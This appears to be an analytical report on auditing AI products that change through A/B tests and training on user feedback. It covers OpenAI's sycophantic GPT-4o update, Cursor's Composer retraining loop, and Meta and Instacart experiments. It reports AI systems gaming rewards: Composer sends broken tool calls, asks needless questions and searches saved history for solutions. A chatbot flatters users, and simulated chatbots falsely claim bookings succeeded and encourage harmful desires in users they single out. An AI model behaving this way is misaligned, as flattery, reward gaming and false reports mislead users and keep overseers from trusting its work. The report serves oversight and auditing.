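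Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

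The effect is statistically significant but small, and it was one of ten planned main outcomes. Only two of the five alternatives had a significant effect on their own. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes more per day on X.

These findings don't contradict the 2020 results, because the two projects tested different changes to the feed. It is more useful to compare who controlled each experiment. Stray and colleagues chose the new rankings themselves and could keep their own record of the posts participants saw, including participants who kept the normal feed. If a platform had made emergency changes during the experiment, the researchers could have looked for a sudden shift in the normal feeds without having to ask the company.

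Working independently of the platforms had its own drawbacks. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. It could reorder only the posts that the platform had already selected, and could not show why the platform had selected them. The results include only the 9,386 people, out of 17,095 who installed the extension, who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. Some of the project's funding came from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which owns none of the three platforms.

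### Outside tools that Meta shut out or closed

Research of this kind also depends on companies not blocking it. Edelson and colleagues at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, in which volunteers used a browser extension to share the political ads that Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, such as advertisers, and cited its duty to protect privacy under the FTC's order. The FTC replied publicly that the order did not prevent research in the public interest. The privacy concern had some basis, since Kogan was also an academic, and his app had collected data about people who never installed it. But the researchers said the Ad Observatory collected ads, not the private information of users' friends.

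In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more data, and Meta says its controlled access protects privacy better. But researchers must apply to use it, and most journalists at commercial news organizations are not eligible.

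## The GPT-4o update that won its A/B test

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after the new version did well in an A/B test. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them absurdly, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is untrue or bad for them.

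Outsiders can reconstruct much of the process from two accounts. OpenAI published one on May 2, 2025. The other, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* by *New York Times* journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), came out later that year and draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### From candidates to rollback

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They were trying out changes that included better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user), fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

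The candidates then went through offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to test skills such as math and coding, as well as personality and safety. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health. No launch test measured sycophancy.

The few candidates with the best scores went into A/B tests, where a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Neither account gives the size of either gain.

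OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good and the users who had tried it liked it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US government agencies, collects users' reports from the time, including a more worrying one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

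Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts differ most on what the staff knew before launch. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed the problem on Slack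 without recording it as a formal test result. The dated messages would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published them.

Accounts of the cause also differ somewhat. In its early assessment, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. An OpenAI model designer, quoted by Georgetown Law, also blamed a system message with unintended effects. OpenAI could have separated these causes by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time. Neither account mentions such a test.

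OpenAI said the version it restored had "more balanced responses". The journalists identify it as GG, released in late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too flattering, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. GG was probably the baseline in HH's A/B test. If so, the test compared a very flattering model with one that already flattered users, and even a good measure of sycophancy would have shown only the latest increase.

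Both accounts have weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the release as an honest mistake, and many of the details in the *Times* come from employees, some of them anonymous, recalling events months later.

### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before April 2025. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Versions that relied heavily on this data improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the data in later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

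A made-up example shows how ratings can produce flattery that nobody asked for. Suppose developers combine two scores for each reply:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight they give to users' approval. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. One reply points out the flaw and scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval. Another praises the plan and scores 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. If w is 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.64, and training moves the model toward honesty. If the developers raise w to 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. They have changed only one number, perhaps because they wanted to listen more closely to users.

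The problem is worse because people usually rate a reply soon after reading it, before they know whether the advice worked. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may regret the rating a year later, after it has already influenced training. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But for the April 2025 update, OpenAI trained the model partly on what users liked, then relied on an A/B test that also measured what users liked. A model that had learned to flatter people would be likely to pass.

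### Selection for return visits

A/B testing can push a model toward flattery even if developers never train it on ratings. The researcher Daniel Paleka compares the process to evolution. Each update changes the model's behavior in many ways, some accidental, and the company keeps the updates that do well on its launch metric. If that metric is retention, the share of users who come back, the company will tend to keep changes that bring people back for any reason.

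Suppose a company tests 20 updates in a year. By accident, ten make its chatbot slightly more flattering and ten make it slightly less so. Flattery slightly increases retention, so six of the more flattering updates pass and four of the less flattering ones do. The company releases those ten, and the chatbot ends the year more flattering than it began, even if nobody at the company noticed.

Flattery is only one behavior that could spread this way. Paleka also suggests that a chatbot might end its answers with unnecessary follow-up questions, encourage emotional attachment, or avoid admitting ignorance so that users don't try a competitor. He proposes testing for such behavior directly.

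Paleka partly concedes that the argument has limits. A decision to release or reject an update carries very little information compared with millions of ratings, so this kind of selection is weak. He did not think it had played a major role in shaping models so far, but he expected it to matter more after OpenAI bought Statsig, an A/B-testing company, in September 2025. He also had to infer that retention was a main metric. Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide some support for this inference, reporting that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025.

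In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It also tracks how often they come back, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

This defense is partly reasonable, since people do return to useful tools. But they may also return because they depend on a chatbot or enjoy its praise, so the company would need other evidence, such as whether users completed their tasks or still thought the advice was good a month later.

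OpenAI already had some reason for caution. In late 2024, it worked with researchers at MIT on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This makes frequent use a poor sign of benefit, though the study does not show that heavy use caused harm, because lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more.

### A harm too rare for the test

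OpenAI could have detected HH's flattery with a modest test, because the behavior was common. Serious harm to a small number of users is much harder to detect. Consider an illustrative A/B test with 10,000 users per variant, in which the new variant doubles the share of users who suffer some serious harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. The company would expect about 10 cases with the old variant and 20 with the new one. The standard error of the difference is

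√(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000 + 0.002 × 0.998 / 10,000) ≈ 0.00055,

so z ≈ 0.001 / 0.00055 ≈ 1.8. That is below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the company would record no significant difference. The number of cases varies by chance, so some tests would cross the threshold, but more than half would miss the doubling. This assumes that someone counts the cases at all, and that the harm appears before the test ends.

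In the earlier chatbot example, a test of the same size was enough to detect the 1.5-point gain in next-day return. A company could therefore detect the commercial benefit and miss the harm in a single test. If it then released the variant to 500 million people, the extra 0.1% would be 500,000 people.

The company would need about 23,500 users per variant to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, which is easy to arrange for a product of ChatGPT's size. Detecting smaller increases requires far more users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised such a rate by a fifth, the company would need about 616,000 users per variant for the same chance of detecting it. Among 500 million users, that increase would mean 70,000 more people showing possible signs.

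These calculations do not show that HH caused a particular number of crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Some of these cases fall outside the few days when HH was live, and a collection of cases cannot show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway.

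### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two statements, OpenAI promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
- let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good;
- give more weight to spot checks by staff;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction;
- let some users volunteer to try certain updates early;
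- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

By late July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

A week later, OpenAI released its first substantial figures in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the new model. According to the report, developers scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

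That was an improvement in disclosure, since it described how the model behaved with actual users. But OpenAI gave only the relative change. If 10% of GPT-4o's replies had been sycophantic, a 69% drop would leave 3.1%, whereas a starting rate of 1% would leave 0.31%. OpenAI also did not explain in the card whether the training score came from the same grader as the test results. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well with that grader.

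Some important tests still came after launch. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with users who show signs of delusions or mania. It ran them on the version of GPT-5 it had used in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental-health cases. An update on October 3 raised these figures to 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI built the tests from situations its models handled badly, so the August version's low scores do not reflect its performance in ordinary conversations. But OpenAI could not have considered these scores when it launched that version, because the tests did not yet exist.

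### What it publishes about live behavior

OpenAI now measures some harms during A/B tests, but the results can be imprecise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that bad replies in sensitive conversations are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the measurements have "wide error bars". For GPT-5.1 Instant, offline tests and live data suggested slightly more problems with emotional reliance than in the October version, though the live result had low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating.

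OpenAI's 2026 reports contain less detail about live results. In March, its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests, but that OpenAI "did not observe an increase" in bad replies on that subject during online experiments. OpenAI made a similar statement about GPT-5.5 Instant in May. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that a new ChatGPT model did worse on simulated self-harm conversations, by a statistically significant margin, but again found no increase in bad replies in live testing. In both March and August, OpenAI promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

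The live results may well be right. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, and in the August report OpenAI tested the model without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. But the statements about live testing include neither the rates nor the number of users. A company that ran the 10,000-user test above could often truthfully report finding no significant increase, even if the harm had doubled. OpenAI may have used much larger tests, but readers need the sample size or margin of error to judge how reassuring the result is.

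Announcements have improved more clearly. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and told users that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. The notice gave no figures. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site listed reports for incremental updates as well as major models. Sycophancy has become less prominent, and the seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra do not mention it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) commits OpenAI to monitoring live performance after launch, but warns that error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent average use.

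The commercial pressure continues. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. OpenAI also considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026). The company is therefore still optimizing for reactions that flattery can improve, although this doesn't break its promises of May 2025, and some users sincerely prefer a warmer chatbot.

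*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) finds that outsiders have little clear information about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of people, apart from a few reports by the companies themselves.

### What an auditor could have found before launch

In April 2025, OpenAI already had most of the warning signs, spread across several kinds of records, so an auditor with access to those records would not have needed to predict the public reaction.

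| Record | What an auditor could have found |
|---|---|
| Reward settings used to train HH | A new signal based on ratings, and its weight relative to the signal that limited sycophancy |
| List of launch tests | No test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models told them not to be sycophantic |
| A/B test results | Better user reactions and more daily returns, but no measure of flattery |
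| Testers' notes and Slack messages | Concerns that HH felt off and validated users too much |
| Record of the launch decision | Who approved HH, and why the metrics outweighed the testers' concerns |

Georgetown Law asked for much of this information after the rollback, including internal reports of sycophancy, the performance required for launch, and the name of the person who authorized the release.

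The auditor could also have tested HH directly. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and public test sets were available. One simple method is to ask a factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's wrong answer attached, and count how often the model changes its answer to match the user's. With 1,000 such pairs per model, a rise from 5% to 8% would give z ≈ 2.7, which is statistically significant. Running the same pairs on GG and an older version could have shown whether the problem had been growing before HH.

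Tests from new accounts might have missed some of the sycophancy. OpenAI found that memory made it worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* also warns that a model's behavior can change over long periods of use. An auditor would therefore have wanted to test accounts with realistic histories or examine privacy-protected samples of conversations from the A/B test.

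Even a good audit might not have stopped the release. OpenAI's testers had raised concerns about the model's behavior, and the company released it anyway. The auditor would have needed the power to delay the release, or at least to require whoever approved it to answer the concerns in writing.

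## A coding model retrained on its users every five hours

In March 2026, the AI coding company Cursor explained how it retrains its Composer model on live use and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands as well as answering questions. Cursor disclosed two cases in which the model learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, but Cursor replaces its versions very quickly. An auditor would therefore learn more from the rules that turn users' behavior into rewards than from testing any one version.

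### From user behavior to a new version

The cycle has five steps, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).
2. The company converts those responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights toward behavior that earned higher rewards.
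4. The team runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations, including a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

Retraining every five hours is meant to keep the training data close to what the current model produces. Once the weights change, the old data comes from a model that is no longer in use, and training on it raises the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

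Cursor first used the method on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of Tab's reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

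0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Three numbers therefore determine how sure the model should be before it interrupts someone.

Outsiders can copy this software, but they don't have access to its users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the Tab loop. Its developers had too few real users, so they asked an AI model to rate suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. A small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above that of a model about 20 times its size. But the same AI judge apparently supplied both the reward and the test score, so the gain may overstate the improvement.

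### The published results

Cursor reported three changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5. It ran them in Auto, a setting that chooses a model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the post does not give the number of users, the length of the tests, the starting rates or any margin of error. It also does not explain how Cursor decides that a message expresses dissatisfaction.

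Sample size matters a great deal for gains this small. If users kept 80% of edits before the change, a 2.28% relative increase would be about 1.8 percentage points. With 10,000 independent edits in each group, z would be about 3.2, which is strong evidence of a real difference. With 1,000, z would be about 1.0, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Cursor has enough traffic for very large tests, but readers can't tell whether it ran them.

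Meta disclosed more about its experiment with "Love" reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gives the number of prompts, the starting rate of 0.1% and confidence intervals. The intervals run from 19% to 37% for the 28% gain and from under 1% to 19% for the 9.7% gain. They are probably too narrow, because Meta randomly assigned users but calculated the uncertainty as if every prompt were independent, and one user may leave many "Love" reactions.

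Cursor also doesn't say which checkpoints it compared. At one release every five hours, it could release 33 versions during a week-long test. If the new version kept changing, the results measure the effect of the loop over that period rather than the quality of any one model. If Cursor froze a checkpoint, the results apply to a model it may have replaced many times since.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

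Composer reads files and runs commands by sending instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never earned it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky.

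Cursor has not published Composer's actual rewards, but Tab's simplified numbers show why both tricks paid off.

| Situation | Composer's action | Average reward before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task with a 10% chance of success | Makes a real attempt | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Same task | Sends a broken tool call | None (example discarded) | −0.25 |
| Edit with a 10% chance of being kept | Makes the edit | −0.15 | Not published |
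| Same edit | Asks a question | 0 | Not published |

Discarding an example has a similar effect here to giving it a reward of zero, though the two are not quite the same. Training makes honest attempts less likely when they usually fail, but it never makes broken calls less likely.

With these numbers, the model would still make any edit with more than a 25% chance of success. In Cursor's real reward function, a quirk kept the incentive from ever reversing, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the company had not intervened. The team was tracking the percentage of responses that contained edits, noticed the decline and changed the reward. Cursor does not say how long the problem lasted or how many users it affected.

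This failure could also have improved one of Cursor's published measures. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80 of them. It then stops making the ten riskiest edits, four of which users would have kept. Users now keep 76 of 90 edits, so the share they keep rises from 80% to 84% even though they get four fewer useful edits. To detect this, readers would need the number of edits as well as the share that users kept.

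Cursor reported that the retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, although the model showed them fewer.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores data. But they argue that live use also makes hacking easier to catch. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", they say, because real programmers want working code and complain when they don't get it, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

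Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that might earn more reward there. Cursor's Lee Robinson gives an example in a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). During training, agents searched a project's saved history for the finished solution to their task. Cursor now removes that history before each run.

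The two disclosed failures support the argument less well. Broken calls and needless questions both protected the model's reward, so more training would have made them worse. Cursor caught the second because its staff were watching a separate measurement, and the post does not say how they found the first. According to the post, a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but in both cases it didn't.

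#### What happened in simulations

A more serious objection is that some users may reward the cheating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a flight or other ticket and received an error the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

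In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as a wish to use drugs. Most gave better feedback for responsible advice, but some gave better feedback for encouragement. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still advising everyone else appropriately. An average over all users would barely show the change.

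The usual safeguards did not reliably help. The harmful models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better after additional safety training. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

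These experiments show that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. No real users took part, and the researchers designed the simulated feedback to reward bad behavior in certain cases. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users respond this way.

Programmers can also judge what they're given better than someone asking a chatbot for therapy, because they can run the code. But Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A programmer can notice a crash in that time, but may not discover a security flaw for months.

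#### What happened with real users

Later work at Meta offers evidence for both sides. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which the team optimized for engagement. The team developed eight of these versions after the public launch and tested each on live users for seven days. A separate model that scores replies (a reward model) rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons based on user conversations. But in the live test, the number of active users hardly changed and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had trained the model too hard on a flawed score, and now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

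In that case, real users exposed a problem that the reward model had missed. But the live test measured engagement, so it could not have exposed a character that kept people talking in a harmful way. Nie and colleagues also found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, and relied mostly on trained annotators.

In the Love experiment, the version that earned the most hearts also ended conversations needlessly. It used the word "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its reward also led it to ask too few follow-up questions, about half as many as the original, whereas Composer's reward had led it to ask too many.

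The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommendation system, argues, as Cursor does, that direct user feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking. In the report's A/B test, training on that feedback increased time in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for training on a reward model. The difference is small, and time in the app does not measure reward hacking.

Users may also adapt to a model's faults instead of reporting them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a model can score better by changing what people ask for, without getting better at any particular request. A programmer who learns that an agent fails at large changes may ask only for small ones, and the company would then record fewer failures. The paper also notes that users sometimes need time to discover what a better model can do, so a company can't solve the problem just by ignoring changes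 in users' requests.

Real users are therefore a useful check on faults that they notice and the reward penalizes, but not on hidden faults, delayed harm or behavior that some of them like.

### Up to 576 versions in four months

At one version every five hours, Cursor could release up to 576 versions in 120 days, which is about the length of each reporting period under Meta's housing-ad settlement. The real number is probably lower, since five hours was the fastest pace and some checkpoints presumably failed their evaluations. Tab's cycle took one and a half to two hours.

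An audit of one version would cover less than 0.2% of that maximum. If a fault lasts for two and a half days, or 12 versions, before the company fixes it, an auditor who tests the product once a month has about an 8% chance of testing it while the fault is present.

A company's own checks can also miss gradual drift. If each version is 0.1% worse than the last at some task, and the evaluation can't detect drops smaller than 2%, every version will pass a comparison with its predecessor. After 100 versions, or about three weeks, performance would be 9.5% lower. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

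Cursor may no longer retrain its model every five hours, though by early December there was no public sign either way. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Bonifacic reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) that the editor became Grok Build in late November. One newer model, Grok 4.5, was trained partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that captured developers working with agents.

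### Auditing the reward

The reward definition changes less often than the model and helps explain how the model is likely to change. Without testing any version of the model, an auditor who read that Cursor discarded invalid tool calls could have asked what would happen if Composer broke a call on purpose. The definition would need to include the data the company excludes as well as the scores it assigns, because the exclusion caused this failure.

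The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), however, describes staff watching for unexpected behavior during training and occasionally adding new rewards in response. For example, they noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use none of its tools except the terminal. They also penalized it for creating to-do lists and leaving the items unfinished. A dated history of these changes would show an auditor which problems the company had found and how it had responded. If Cursor changed the reward twice a month, the auditor would have eight changes to review in four months instead of hundreds of models.

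*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a document of this kind. Designers would record what they want the system to optimize and why, then update the report as they learn how the system behaves in use. A changelog would let users and other outsiders follow the revisions. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) extends the idea to systems that do not formally use reinforcement learning but still change in response to data. These would include a chatbot that a company adjusts through A/B tests.

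Reading the reward's definition is not always enough. Cursor's engineers knew their own rules and still did not foresee both failures. In Meta's experiment, the reward was itself a trained model that predicted whether a reply would receive a heart. That definition does not reveal that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. An auditor could find such a pattern in the reward model by comparing its scores for the same reply with and without a farewell. The result would remain useful for as long as the company kept that reward model, even if it trained new versions of the chatbot.

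## Which hidden changes outsiders can detect

Most users of an AI product never see its reward definition or test results, but they can notice changes, compare what they see with what other users see, or run statistical tests on the replies. These methods work fairly well for prices, missing features and swapped models, but much less well for small shifts in what a chatbot recommends or argues. They also rarely reveal why a company made a change.

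### Two tests that Claude Code users noticed

In March 2026, a paying user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, noticed that its plans had become terse. In plan mode, Claude Code writes a proposed plan and waits for approval before it edits any files. The user published a complaint, and the Anthropic engineer responsible for the test replied in public.

The engineer hypothesized that shorter plans would make people hit their usage limits less often without making the results worse. A few thousand users received the strictest variant, which capped plans at 40 lines. Early results showed little effect on how often people hit their limits, so the engineer ended the test.

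The user could see that the plans were short but could not have worked out the cause alone, because a new model, a bug or a permanent change to the instructions might also have shortened them. Someone who had installed Claude Code that week would not have seen the earlier, longer plans and might have assumed that plans were always this brief.

A month later, Anthropic's public pricing page listed Claude Code only on plans costing $100 or more a month, although the $20 plan had included it. Anthropic had not announced the change, and *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. Anthropic's head of growth then wrote on Twitter that this was a test on "~2% of new prosumer signups" (new individual customers) and that existing subscribers were unaffected. Willison doubted the figure at first because everyone he had talked to could see the new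 page. The head of growth explained that updating the public page and documentation for everyone had been a mistake. Anthropic changed them back, though the test itself may have continued.

Outsiders discovered this test only because of that mistake. They could confirm the change because the Internet Archive had saved the previous day's page, which still listed Claude Code under the $20 plan. Without the mistake, only a small share of new customers would have seen the different offer, and few would have known what other people were offered.

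### Volunteers with the same shopping cart

Having many people look at the same thing at the same time is a more reliable way to find a test. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) used this method on Instacart, a US grocery delivery company. Instacart had bought a firm that made price-testing software, and it told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

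Groundwork, an economic think tank, ran five tests in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the media group More Perfect Union. Each test covered one Safeway or Target store. Volunteers joined a video call, or in one case met in a conference room, and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. They chose in-store pickup where they could, to exclude delivery costs, and sent in screenshots of the prices. The researchers removed incomplete or incorrect files, then analyzed data from 193 of the 437 people who had submitted it.

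About 74% of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Among items whose price varied, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest and was up to 23% above it. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%.

Groundwork estimates that these price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That figure applies the 7% gap to a year's groceries, so it roughly compares a family that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, few families would always get the highest total. In the study, one shopper with the lowest total had the highest price for peanut butter.

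Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It also said only ten retailers ran such tests and most customers saw the standard price. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, which gives some support to the claim about personal data. But their volunteers did not represent the US population, and 193 people may be too few to reveal a small link.

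The study also could not identify the standard price. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of volunteers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and 8% saw it at $3.99. The screenshots would look the same whether Instacart had charged most people extra or given a few people a discount.

Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large the charge should be. It said those tests had ended. On December 22, 2025, Instacart ended the wider program that showed customers different prices for the same item at the same store and time, the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). By then the FTC was also investigating Instacart, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing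 Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

The method works well for prices because a price is a single number that should be the same for everyone at the same store and time. If two volunteers see $3.99 and $4.79, they have found a difference without statistics. Chatbot replies vary too much for such a simple comparison.

### How large a panel would need to be

Suppose a company gives a variant to a share *s* of its users, chosen at random. The chance that a panel of *n* users includes at least one person with the variant is

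1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 2% of users get a variant, a panel needs 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a panel member who gets the variant also has to notice and report it. If only one in five would do so, the effective share falls to 0.4% and the panel needs 748 people.

| Share of users with the variant | Panel for a 95% chance of including one | Panel if one in five notices |
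|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 29 |
| 8% | 36 | 186 |
| 2% | 149 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 |

The Instacart tests had about 39 usable volunteers each. A sample that size has a 96% chance of including someone from a price group containing 8% of shoppers, but only about a 55% chance for a group containing 2%.

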